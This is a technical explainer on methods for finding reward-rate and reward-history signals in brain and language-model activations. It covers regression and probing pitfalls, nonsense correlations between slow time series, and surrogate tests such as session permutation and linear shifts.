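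Models of choice keep a separate average of past rewards for each action, called its action value. In the version in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018), the agent updates only the value of the action it has just chosen. With a = 0.05, the weight of a past reward halves after 13.5 choices of that action, or about 68 steps if the agent chooses it a fifth of the time. An overall reward rate changes at every step, whichever action the agent chooses.

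### Encoding and decoding

An encoding regression predicts each unit from the reward average, where a unit is one dimension of the activation vector or one feature of a dictionary:

x_(i,t) = b_0 + b_1 V_t + b_2 z_t + noise.

Here z_t stands for one or more competing variables, such as the last reward. A decoding regression is a linear probe that predicts the reward average from all the units at once.

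Encoding shows which units follow the average and how much of their variance it explains beyond competing variables. Its main drawback is the number of tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) used a model with 8,192 activation dimensions per layer. At a 5% threshold, about 410 of them would pass by chance even if the tests were valid.

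Encoding can also miss a signal that is spread over several units. In the earlier example of two activations, s + 3f and s - 3f, the slow signal s explains only 10% of the variance of each, but decoding would find it because the average of the two is exactly s.

A decoder can construct a quantity that no unit encodes. Suppose rewards arrive independently and the activations contain two reward averages, with learning rates a = 0.01 and a = 0.2. A weighted sum of the two matches an average with a = 0.05 with an R-squared of 0.82. An analyst who tried only a = 0.05 would report a memory with a half-life of 13.5 actions, although the network's memories have half-lives of 69 and 3 actions. Encoding regressions over a range of learning rates would reveal the two actual averages.

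A decoder's failure also doesn't establish that the network lacks the information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, in which a probe's cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the label, minus the information the representation carries about it, plus the probe's own approximation error. Poor accuracy may come entirely from the approximation error, for example if the network stores the logarithm of the reward rate and the probe is linear.

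### Choosing the learning rate

Neither regression can start until the analyst has chosen a. A common choice in neuroscience is the rate that best explains the subject's behaviour. For two actions with values Q_1 and Q_2, the standard model makes the probability of choosing action 1

1 / (1 + exp[-β(Q_1 - Q_2)]),

where β controls how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. The analyst picks the a and β that make the recorded choices most likely, then computes the values step by step. Because the activations play no part in this fit, the later regression has no free timescale to adjust in its own favour.

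The method still misses many real signals. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons, each of which followed exactly one action value, and the regression identified only 42% of them. Most of the misses came from randomness in the neurons' firing, and a small part came from error in the fitted values. The method also requires behaviour to depend on past rewards in the way the model assumes, and a network may hold a reward average over a different timescale from the average that drives its choices.

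Another option is to compute the average for a grid of learning rates and keep the rate whose average best explains an activation. Choosing the best of many rates inflates the fit, so the final R-squared should come from runs that weren't used to choose the rate.

The most flexible option gives each past reward its own weight:

x_(i,t) = b + h_1 R_(t-1) + h_2 R_(t-2) + ... + h_K R_(t-K) + noise.

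If the activation follows an EMA, the weights shrink by a factor of 1 - a with each action further back, and fitting an exponential curve to them gives a. The weights can also show that the memory isn't exponential. However, each weight is estimated imprecisely. Suppose an EMA with a = 0.05 explains 9% of an activation's variance, the remaining noise is independent between actions, and the run has 1,000 actions. The weight on the latest reward is then about three standard errors from zero, and the weight on the reward 14 actions earlier is only about one and a half. Few weights would be significant on their own, but the fitted curve can be.

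How often the environment changes suggests a plausible range for the EMA's rate, a. If each action of the agent with irregular rewards has a 1-in-300 chance of ending the current rich or lean period, the EMA that tracks its chance of reward most accurately has a = 0.02, a half-life of 34 actions. With a much higher rate, the EMA would mostly reflect random variation in individual rewards, and with a much lower one, it would respond too slowly when the period changes.

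### Why learning rates are hard to tell apart

Two averages of the same rewards resemble each other even when their learning rates differ by a factor of two. Let the rewards be independent with variance s², and let the learning rates be a and b. The reward j steps before the latest has weight a(1 - a)^j in one average and b(1 - b)^j in the other, so their covariance is

s² ab [1 + (1 - a)(1 - b) + (1 - a)²(1 - b)² + ...] = s² ab/(a + b - ab).

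The variances are s² a/(2 - a) and s² b/(2 - b), as for any EMA of white noise. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives

correlation = √[ab(2 - a)(2 - b)] / (a + b - ab).

For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is √0.0684/0.28, or 0.93. The table lists values for other pairs. With a learning rate of 1, the weighted history contains only the last reward.

| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
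|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | | | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | | | | 0.60 |

If an activation follows the exponentially weighted average with learning rate a = 0.1, an analyst who assumes 0.05 or 0.2 still explains about 87% as much variance as with the correct rate, so the curve of R-squared against learning rate is nearly flat around its peak. If the correct average explains 9% of an activation's variance and the one with a = 0.2 explains 7.8%, it takes about 480 actions before the data favour the correct rate by 20 to 1 on average, and more if the noise varies slowly.

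Putting both averages into one regression doesn't help much, because they are so correlated that the standard error of each weight is 2.8 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The correlation is stronger when rewards come in rich and lean periods. In the agent's environment, this raises the correlation between the averages with a = 0.01 and a = 0.05 from 0.74 to 0.83.

Large, sudden changes in reward are more informative about the learning rate a. After a switch from low to high reward, an average with a = 0.2 moves halfway to its new value in about three actions, while one with a = 0.1 takes about seven. The analyst can see this difference by aligning many switches and averaging over them. Without many such switches, reporting the range of learning rates that fit almost equally well is more honest than reporting only the best one.

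### Quantities that resemble a reward rate

An activation that correlates with the reward average may follow some other function of the rewards. In most tasks, these other functions rise and fall with the reward rate, but each can be separated from it by a simple task.

| Quantity | Task in which it parts from the reward rate |
|---|---|
| Value of the present state (expected future reward) | Before each action, a randomly chosen light shows whether the action can pay. The light changes the expected reward but not the past rewards. |
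| Value of each action | Two levers swap their chances of paying. Once the agent has changed levers, it earns as much as before, but both action values have changed. |
| Reward prediction error | Every action pays one unit. The rate stays high, and the errors shrink to zero. |
| Cumulative reward | A lean period follows a rich one. The total keeps growing while the rate falls. |
| Last reward | An action goes unrewarded in a rich period. The last reward is zero, and the rate is still high. |

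The analyst can make only some of these comparisons for the agent with irregular rewards. The last reward is easy to rule out by comparing activations after unrewarded actions in rich and lean periods, since 80% of actions go unrewarded even in rich periods. State value is harder to rule out because a rich period predicts more reward to come.

In an environment with distinct states, such as the squares of a grid, averaging activations over all the agent's visits to a state keeps what depends on the state and removes most of what depends on recent reward. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits value models to these means. To estimate a reward rate instead, one would subtract each state's mean from the activations and regress the remainder on the reward average. The separation fails if the agent reaches some states mainly in periods of high reward.

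The reward schedule can make action values hard to distinguish from the overall reward rate. In the simulated task of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, the two actions are rewarded with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 and 0.1 across four blocks. An agent that always picks the better action has reward rates of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 per trial. Across the blocks, this rate has a correlation of 0.71 with each action's reward probability and is an exact linear function of the sum of the two probabilities. A regression on block averages therefore cannot distinguish a unit that follows the reward rate from one that follows the sum of the action values.

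*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed rat experiments in which the reward probabilities of the two sides were 0.72 and 0.12, or 0.63 and 0.21, with the higher probability on either side. Each pair adds up to 0.84, so a rat that chose at random would average 0.42 rewards per trial in every block, while one that always chose the better side would average 0.72 or 0.63. Because the schedule varies the action values a lot and the reward rate only a little, it is better suited to a search for action values than to a search for the reward rate.

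Shin and colleagues used the sum of the two learned action values as a proxy for state value, and their difference as a proxy for the tendency to choose one side. Depending on the brain area, 26% to 63% of the rat neurons that tracked an action value also tracked the sum, and 13% to 43% also tracked the difference. A neuron that tracked the overall reward rate would probably be among those that tracked the sum, because recent rewards on either side raise both the reward rate and the sum. The experiments did not determine how many such neurons there were.

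Prediction errors have a less obvious connection with the reward rate. In the Rescorla-Wagner model each error equals the change in V divided by a, so the errors over a long run add up to (V_end - V_start)/a and average almost zero. The temporal-difference (TD) error of reinforcement learning adds the value of the next state. Without discounting it is

δ_t = R_t + V(s_(t+1)) - V(s_t).

Summing these TD errors cancels the value of each intermediate state, which appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the total reward plus the difference between the last and first values, so over a long run the mean TD error is the mean reward. An EMA of a unit that encodes TD errors could therefore look like a reward rate, even though the unit responds only to surprises. Some versions of the TD error subtract the average reward at every step, which makes the mean zero again.

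### Reward histories in the brain

The method was developed in studies of animals choosing between options whose rewards change over time. In *Matching Behavior and the Representation of Value in the Parietal Cortex*, Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (2004) let monkeys choose between a red and a green target by moving their eyes. The ratio of the two colours' reward rates ranged from 1:1 to 8:1 and changed without warning every 100 to 200 trials. The monkeys divided their choices in about the same ratio as their rewards and adjusted quickly after each change.

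Sugrue and colleagues modelled this with an exponentially weighted sum of the rewards from each colour, which they called its local income. The probability of choosing red was

local income from red / (local income from red + local income from green).

The weights that best predicted the choices fell to 1/e over about nine choices, equivalent to a learning rate of 0.105 and a half-life of about six choices. In simulations of 250,000 choices, a model with the best timescale collected 93% of the rewards that an ideal player who knew the true rates would get. Each monkey's fitted timescale was within one standard error of that optimum.

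They then recorded 62 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which helps direct eye movements, and regressed each neuron's firing before the movement on the fractional income of the chosen colour. They ran separate regressions for movements towards and away from the neuron's preferred location, so movement direction could not produce the result. The effect was significant in 43 neurons, and adding the speed, size and accuracy of the movements to the regressions reduced it by only 14% on average.

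Fractional income is relative, so doubling the rewards from both colours wouldn't change it. A second task incidentally tested whether the neurons encoded the reward rate, which is the denominator of the fraction. The monkeys saw only one target in that task, so the local income from that target was an average of all recent rewards, and none of the neurons responded to it. The fractional income signal was also absent at the start of each trial and developed over several hundred milliseconds, so it forms a slow series only when sampled once per trial. Sugrue and colleagues concluded that some other brain area probably keeps the running estimate.

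A timescale fitted to behaviour is a poor predictor of individual neurons' timescales. Six monkeys played a guessing game against a computer that rewarded them for matching its choice. Regressions on the rewards from the current trial and the previous five, with a free weight for each, revealed a memory of reward in 537 of 681 cortical neurons. A single exponential best described half of these memories, and a sum of two exponentials best described the rest. The timescales ranged from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds, and about 20% of all the neurons had one longer than a trial. Neurons recorded simultaneously had unrelated timescales, so day-to-day changes in a single shared timescale can't explain the spread. The correlation between the neurons' timescales and those fitted to the monkeys' choices was only 0.12.

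Where the two exponentials had opposite signs, their sum was roughly the latest reward minus an average of past rewards, which resembles a prediction error more than a reward rate. The size of the memory signal also varied within each trial, in proportion to the neuron's average firing at that moment. Pooling all moments of the trial would therefore have blurred the signal.

*Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex supports hyperbolic behavior* reports a similar spread in retrosplenial cortex. Some neurons there lost the trace of a reward quickly, while others still carried it five trials later. The paper proposes that a mixture of fast and slow exponentials produces behaviour with a hyperbolic memory, which drops steeply at first and then has a long tail. A decoder that pools many units could also have such a tail, in which case no single learning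 rate would describe its output, even if each unit's memory decayed exponentially.

None of this work required an overall reward rate. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, give a reason why an animal would need one. An animal that spends τ seconds on an action gives up, on average, τ times its reward rate ρ. Acting faster costs energy, which their model sets at C/τ. If the timing has no other effect, the total cost is

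C/τ + ρτ,

and it is smallest at τ = √(C/ρ). When the reward rate quadruples, the best time per action halves, even for actions such as grooming that earn nothing. An estimate of ρ would let an animal speed up everything at once, before it had relearned the value of any particular action.

Niv and colleagues proposed that the slowly changing background level of dopamine carries this estimate, while brief bursts signal prediction errors. In their simulation, lowering ρ by 60% made rats press a lever less often, mostly when each food pellet required many presses, as in real rats with depleted dopamine. This evidence is indirect because it comes from counts of lever presses, not from comparing dopamine levels with past rewards. A later experiment on people, *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost*, contradicts the proposal. Changing dopamine did not affect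 the estimated cost of time but altered how much effort a given reward was worth.

The theory also implies that any regression on past rewards can miss part of the signal. A rat that becomes hungry can expect each pellet to be worth more, and Niv and colleagues argue that its reward estimate should rise immediately, before it has eaten anything. A signal that reflected this estimate would jump while the EMA of past rewards stayed flat, and the regression would treat the jump as noise.

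### Reward signals in artificial networks

A recurrent network can learn from rewards without changing its weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained recurrent agents across many bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Training adjusted the connection weights until the network's activations implemented a second learning algorithm. Such a network is a natural place to look for reward averages, but learning a bandit task is weak evidence that the network tracks an overall reward rate, because the task only requires the agent to identify the option with the higher reward.

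Demircan and colleagues looked for the variables of reinforcement learning in the language model Llama 3 70B. In their first task, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward that depended on both choices. Each of the 100 experiments had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven, and the model's only information about the rewards came from its prompt. A model that learns the value of future rewards fitted Llama's choices better than one that uses only the immediate reward.

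They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers, using the token just before each choice, and correlated every feature with the variables of the fitted learner. The best match for the TD error was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Picking the highest correlation among so many features inflates it, so the intervention is stronger evidence. Switching this feature off made the model's choices clearly worse and less like those of the fitted learner. Switching off the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make the choices less like the learner's.

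In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of simulated agents that were learning to cross a 5-by-5 grid. Four features, each in a different layer, had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error and were important for its predictions, while switching off control features had little effect. Other features tracked action values. In a third task, which had no rewards, features also matched the TD errors that arise in learning which items follow which, so a feature that resembles a TD error need not be related to reward.

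For comparison, Demircan and colleagues also fitted a learner that ignores future rewards. Its values are exponentially weighted averages of immediate reward, which makes them close to a reward rate, and some features correlated with them too. But the learner keeps a separate average for each combination of state and action. They did not test an average over all rewards. Because rewards never changed in the basic version of the first task, such an average would mostly have reflected how much the model had learned.

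*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* studies models that solve mathematics problems and other tasks, where the only reward is whether the final answer is correct. It defines the state value as the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from the current point. A small nonlinear probe learned to predict this value from one layer's activations. After removing the probe's inputs with the smallest weights, the paper found that fewer than 1% of the activation dimensions, which it calls value neurons, were enough for this prediction.

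Before the models wrote anything, the value neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two sets of problems. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the whole layer reached 0.60, and question length alone reached 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons did on both sets. The value neurons' predictions may therefore depend partly on the apparent difficulty of long questions.

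Setting a selected 1% of the dimensions to zero in a single early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer. Zeroing random dimensions instead left accuracy at 74.6%. Accuracy on factual recall changed by less than four points in the one layer where the paper tested it. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary because the selected dimensions may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward.

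The paper also describes "dopamine neurons", which predict the change in the probability of success from one paragraph to the next. The researchers estimated that probability by letting the model finish its answer several times from each paragraph break. They trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3, so its accuracy on paragraphs with smaller changes is unknown. Using this probe to choose the best of four candidate continuations raised average accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative, in which the model rated its own candidates. The work deals with state value and TD error, not reward rate, which has no meaning within a problem that gives a single reward at the end.

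Nobody appears to have isolated a running reward rate in the activations of a language-model agent, though a published result may exist under another name. One reason is the design of the tasks. In *TextBandit* (2025), a language model repeatedly chooses among two to five options and learns only from sentences that tell it whether it earned a token. The complete record of rewards makes every regression described above possible, but each option's chance of giving a token is fixed, at 65% and 30% in the two-option version. A model that starts by guessing earns a token 47.5% of the time and can improve to 65%, so its reward rate changes mainly as it learns, and a time-index variable would fit almost as well. To separate the reward rate from learning, a task would need to make all the options better or worse together, at times the model can't predict. It would also need to include a decision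 that depends on the overall rate, such as whether to pay a fee and move to a new set of options, because otherwise the model has little reason to compute that rate.

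## Why unrelated slow signals appear correlated

An activation can correlate strongly with a reward average simply because both change slowly, even if the network has no information about reward. The usual significance test then gives false positives far too often, because it treats every step as independent evidence.

In a deliberately absurd demonstration, *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) correlated the firing rates of 40,010 neurons, from public recordings of 58 mice, with the price of Bitcoin at the time, minute by minute. The correlation was significant at the 5% level for 70.5% of the neurons. When Meijer replaced the price with random numbers, it was significant for 4.9%, close to the 5% expected by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold in proportion to the number of tests, 34.7% of the neurons still correlated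 significantly with the price. The share of significant correlations dropped sharply when Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the price.

### The assumption that fails

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, argued that correlations between unrelated time series can look significant because the usual formula for the standard error assumes independent observations. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England both fell, and their yearly values had a correlation of 0.95. If the 46 years were independent and the two quantities unrelated, the correlation would have a standard error of 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed correlation is 6.45 times that, which should almost never happen by chance.

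A common explanation was that both quantities depended on time. Yule found this unsatisfying because time is not a cause. He argued that the correlation was a coincidence, and that the formula had made such a coincidence look impossible. The formula assumes that each value is an independent draw, but in these series a high value one year makes a high value likely the next.

Yule illustrated the consequences with two sine waves of the same period, one a quarter of a period behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a whole period, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or -1. Yule worked out the correlations for stretches of between a tenth and nine tenths of a period. The possible values moved closer to zero as the stretch got longer, but the most common ones were always those furthest from zero. Unrelated signals therefore often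 correlate strongly when the run is short compared with their timescales.

### How many steps a slow run is worth

The size of the error is easy to calculate for autoregressive signals. Let x and y be independent, each with mean zero and variance one, and let their autocorrelations at lag k be r1^k and r2^k. Over n steps, their sample correlation is roughly the average of the products x_t y_t. Products k steps apart have a covariance of (r1 r2)^k, so for a long run the variance of the average is

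(1/n)[1 + 2 r1 r2 + 2 (r1 r2)² + ...] = (1/n)(1 + r1 r2)/(1 - r1 r2).

Independent steps would give 1/n. The run is therefore worth only

n(1 - r1 r2)/(1 + r1 r2)

independent steps, which is its effective sample size. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, give the variance formula, and *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses the effective sample size to test correlations in climate data.

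A reward average with a learning rate of 0.05 has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95 if rewards are independent. If an activation has the same autocorrelation, the product r1 r2 is 0.9025, and the effective sample size for 1,000 actions is 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level then rises from 0.06 to about 0.27. The table gives other cases for 1,000 steps, using a normal approximation.

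| r1 | r2 | Effective sample size | Correct 5% threshold | False positives with the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 600 | 0.08 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 356 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 105 | 0.19 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.27 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.62 | 84% |

The first row shows that one slow signal doesn't cause extra false positives if the other is white noise. They appear when both signals are slow, and a reward rate is slow by definition. Longer runs don't lower the percentages in the last column, because the usual threshold and the spread of chance correlations shrink at the same rate.

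The formula uses only the autocorrelation at lag 1, which can badly understate slowness. In the earlier example, a signal with r = 0.99 is mixed with white noise of nine times its variance, so the mixture's autocorrelation at lag 1 is only 0.099. If the reward average has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, the formula gives 828 effective samples for 1,000 steps. Summing the products of the two autocorrelations over all lags gives only 240. A test that assumes 828 would have a false positive rate of about 29%.

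Using all lags is also difficult, because the analyst has to estimate each autocorrelation from the same short run. The estimated variance can even be negative. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* notes that the usual remedy is to set it to 1/n, which is the same as making no correction. Slow signals cause the same problem in brain imaging. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) shows that Fisher's transformation, a standard way to make the variance of correlations uniform, fails for these signals.

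### Why more data can make it worse

A random walk is the autoregressive process with r = 1. The effect of each random push never decays, and the effective sample size formula gives zero. A random walk has no timescale of its own, so after rescaling, a walk of 10,000 steps looks much like one of 100, with a few broad swings across the whole run. The correlation between two walks depends mainly on whether these few swings happen to line up, so extra steps don't bring it closer to zero. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that for long independent walks, the standard deviation of this correlation is nearly 0.5. In their simulations with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from -0.83 to 0.83.

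The correlation needed for significance at the usual 5% level falls from 0.28 at 50 steps to 0.02 at 10,000, so nearly every pair of long random walks passes. Granger and Newbold simulated 100 pairs of 50 steps each, and even at this length about three quarters were significant. The usual standard error was too small by a factor of 5.6, so a t-value needed to exceed 11.2, not 2, to count as significant. The standard error's factor grows with the square root of the number of steps and would be about 56 for walks of 5,000 steps.

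Few activations can drift without limit, because most networks rescale them at every layer. But a signal with a timescale of 1,000 steps behaves much like a random walk over a run of 200. The chance correlation shrinks once the run is many timescales long, but it shrinks slowly. For two signals with r = 0.99, the 5% threshold falls to 0.1 only after about 38,000 steps, compared with 384 for independent values. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) treats this long-run case for the continuous-time version of the autoregressive process.

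Granger and Newbold advised economists to analyse step-to-step changes as well as values. The changes in a random walk are white noise, and in their simulations 2% to 10% of tests on changes were significant. They cite a regression of British consumption on spending and money supply whose adjusted R-squared fell from 0.99 to -0.03 when it used changes instead of values.

When the target is slow, using differencing as a remedy removes most of the signal and amplifies fast noise. Suppose a reward average with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95 explains 9% of an activation's variance, and the rest is white noise. The reward average and the activation have a correlation of 0.30, but their step-to-step changes have a correlation of only 0.07.

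### Probes and held-out steps

A probe with more inputs is more likely to match a slow target by chance. When Granger and Newbold regressed one random walk on five unrelated ones, 96% of the regressions were significant, and the average adjusted R-squared was 0.59.

In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris simulated ten neurons over 200 trials. Each neuron's firing rate drifted and made about two larger shifts per session. The target was either a block variable, which switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, or a continuous variable generated the same way as the firing rates. Neither target was connected to the neurons, yet the standard test for a multiple regression was significant in all 1,000 simulations.

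Harris tested the regression on held-out trials, but this did not solve the problem. The table shows how often the unrelated neurons improved predictions on those trials.

| Held-out trials | Block variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Consecutive stretches | 54% | 92% |
| Always later than the training trials | 1% | 61% |

A test trial chosen at random has close neighbours in the training set, and slow signals hardly change between neighbours. A chance correlation that the regression has fitted can therefore persist in the test trials, even if they come from a separate stretch of the same session. The same applies to a probe trained on some tokens of a document and tested on others.

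Harris therefore defines a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of an experiment, with the same weights each time. Neuroscientists often can't test this because they can't record from the same neurons again. A network has the same units in every run, so an analyst can check whether the same weights work on held-out runs, as with SFA. However, a signal that only tracks elapsed time would also pass this test.

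### The case against action-value neurons

In neuroscience, the most detailed argument over this error concerns action values, the average rewards that a learner tracks for each action. Many studies had reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure, represent action values. They usually counted a neuron if its spike count had a significant regression coefficient on exactly one of two action values.

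Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this criterion to neurons that couldn't represent any value. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates started at 2.5 spikes per second and took a small random step after every trial. They then paired each neuron with action values from a separate simulation of learning. Of these random-walk neurons, 42% met the criterion, although just under 10% should have by chance. Among neurons that did follow an action value, 42% also met it. In these simulations, then, one couldn't tell from the share of neurons that passed whether any of them represented value.

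The same error occurred with real neurons. When their activity was compared with action values from unrelated simulations, 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats met the criterion. So did 43% of neurons from the rat basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. Repeating the four blocks of the task did not reduce the share of false positives.

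Mixing the reward conditions from trial to trial, with a cue for each condition, did not by itself stop the regression from misclassifying random-walk neurons as value neurons, because the learner's estimated values still changed slowly, as did the neurons' activity. The error disappeared when Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein regressed activity in late trials on the actual reward probabilities, which varied at random between trials in the mixed design. This test classified 59% of true value neurons and 8.5% of random-walk neurons as value neurons, against a chance level of 9.5%.

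That design could not be applied to existing recordings, so for those they proposed a permutation test across sessions. If a neuron follows an action value, its activity should match the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. They regressed each neuron's activity on the values from every session and used the resulting t-values to set that neuron's significance threshold. In simulations, the test classified about 10% of random-walk neurons as action-value neurons, as expected by chance, and 29% of true action-value neurons.

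They then applied the permutation test to the basal ganglia recordings, using the values from the animals' own behaviour. At the 1% level, 32% of the neurons passed the ordinary regression, but only 3.6% passed the permutation test. With two tests at the 1% level, about 2% would pass by chance. The permutation test's lower sensitivity is unlikely to explain such a large drop unless the sessions closely resembled each other, so most of the apparent value signal in these recordings probably came from drift.

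### Choice probability mistaken for value

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's other objection applies even to neurons with no drift. An animal can learn which action to choose without estimating the value of either one, by making an action more likely whenever it is rewarded. They simulated such a learner with neurons whose activity tracked only its policy, the probability of choosing action 1. The usual criterion classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

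The policy rises with Q_1, the value an analyst calculates for action 1, and falls with Q_2, so a policy neuron's activity correlates with both. Because spike counts are noisy, however, often only one correlation is significant, and the criterion treats the other as absent. Adding the animal's choice to the regression reduced the share of misclassified neurons only to 36%.

One suggested test uses the sum of the two values, Q_1 + Q_2, to distinguish neurons that follow a single value (value neurons) from neurons that follow the difference, Q_1 - Q_2 (policy neurons). The covariance of the sum and the difference is the variance of Q_1 minus the variance of Q_2, so if the variances are equal, a policy neuron is uncorrelated with the sum. A value neuron correlates with both the sum and the difference. In the design with mixed conditions, requiring a significant coefficient on both accepted 32%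 of value neurons, 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

### Tests with substitute data

A surrogate test avoids the standard error formula. The analyst measures how well the activations match the real reward record, then repeats the measurement with many substitute records that vary just as slowly but are unrelated to the activations. If k of N substitutes match at least as well as the real record, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 19 substitutes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

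The test's accuracy depends on how the substitutes are made. The simplest way is to shuffle the steps, but this assumes that every order was equally likely, which is false for any slow signal. *Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations* (Yuan, 2023) found false positive rates of 30% to 92% when shuffling was used on simulated populations of microbes. In Meijer's data, 41.5% of neurons still passed the test.

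#### New draws from the same rule

The pseudosession method generates substitute records using the same random rule that produced the original. It suits the agent with irregular rewards because those rewards don't depend on its actions. The analyst simulates new periods of high and low reward, draws new rewards, computes their moving average and refits the regression to the original activations. If 12 of 999 simulated records fit at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013.

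Because every substitute gets its own regression, overfitting improves their fit as much as it improves the real record's. Harris notes that the test is valid for any measure of fit, and that a poor measure only makes the test miss real links. In the simulations, the test's false positive rate stayed at the intended level. A positive result also shows that rewards affect the activations, because chance alone determined the rewards.

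The method fails if the agent influences its rewards, for instance by choosing when to leave a patch, because new draws from the environment's rule would ignore that influence. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* advises experimenters to randomise everything they can, including the intervals between trials, so that they can use such tests later.

#### Records from other runs

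Session permutation takes substitute records from other runs, so it also works for behaviour that nobody controlled. Harris's version adds up the fit between activations and reward record over all runs, then reassigns the records among the runs and recalculates the total. Five runs allow 120 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. The false positive rate again stayed at the intended level in the simulations. Meijer used a version that compared each neuron with Bitcoin prices from 1,000 other times, and 5.6% of neurons passed the test.

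The runs must be independent and take place under the same conditions. Harris warns that if recording quality and an animal's performance both decline from day to day, activity will match behaviour from the same day for that reason alone. Mixing easy and hard tasks creates the same problem with a language-model agent. Difficulty affects both rewards and activations, so each run's activations match its own rewards better than other runs' rewards, even if the model doesn't track reward.

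With three runs, there are only six ways to assign the reward records to runs, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. Yuan developed a test for so few replicates, which checks whether every reward record fits the activations from its own run better than those from any other run. If the activations are held fixed and the records are unrelated to them, run i is the best match for each record with some probability p_i, independently of the other records. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that all n records best match their own runs, p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n, is at most (1/n)^n. This is 1/27, or 0.037, for three runs and 0.004 for four.

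The analyst has to decide beforehand whether to choose a run for each record or a record for each run, or else double the p-value. The test also assumes that the runs are independent repeats of the same process. Yuan used it to confirm a link between swimming speed and alignment in groups of zebrafish, with only three videos.

#### Shifts in time

The linear shift method needs only one run. The analyst compares the middle part of the reward record with the activations from the same steps, then with activations from windows that start up to N steps earlier or later. For a 5% test with N = 19, the conservative version requires the unshifted window to fit better than all 38 shifted ones. In Harris's simulations, this gave false positives in 2.7% of cases for the block variable and 2.9% for the continuous one, and detected real links in 100% and 89% of cases, respectively. In Meijer's data, 4.2%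 of neurons passed the test.

The test requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over the run. Lubana and colleagues found that language-model activations often aren't stationary. The test can also miss a real link if the activation responds to reward with a delay, because a shifted window may then fit best.

Circular shifting keeps all the data by moving steps from the end of the run to the start. Unless the two ends match, this creates a jump that the real series doesn't have. The jump makes the substitutes fit worse, and Harris found many more false positives with circular shifts than with linear ones.

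#### Random phases

Phase randomisation splits a series into waves, gives each wave a random starting point and adds them back together. The result has the same amount of variation at each frequency as the original, so its autocorrelation is nearly the same. A variant, the amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform, also preserves the distribution of values, which matters for spike counts and for sparse features that are usually zero.

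The Fourier transform treats the last step as adjacent to the first, so a series that ends far from where it began seems to contain a sudden jump. Randomising the phases spreads the fast waves that make up this jump over the whole run. The substitutes are therefore rougher than the original and fit slow targets less well. Harris found that false positives rose well above the intended rate. A version based on wavelets, which are short, localised waves, did better but still much worse than linear shifts.

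#### Removing the slowness

Instead of making substitutes, an analyst can try to remove the autocorrelation and then use an ordinary test. One way is to include the activation's previous values in the regression, but this works only if they account for all of its slow variation. Harris fitted a first-order autoregressive model to the simulated neurons and targets, but slow trends remained and the test still gave too many false positives. When previous activations also carry the reward signal, including them removes part of the effect the analyst is looking for. Harris still recommends combining this step with linear shifts, where it can't increase false positives even if it leaves some autocorrelation behind.

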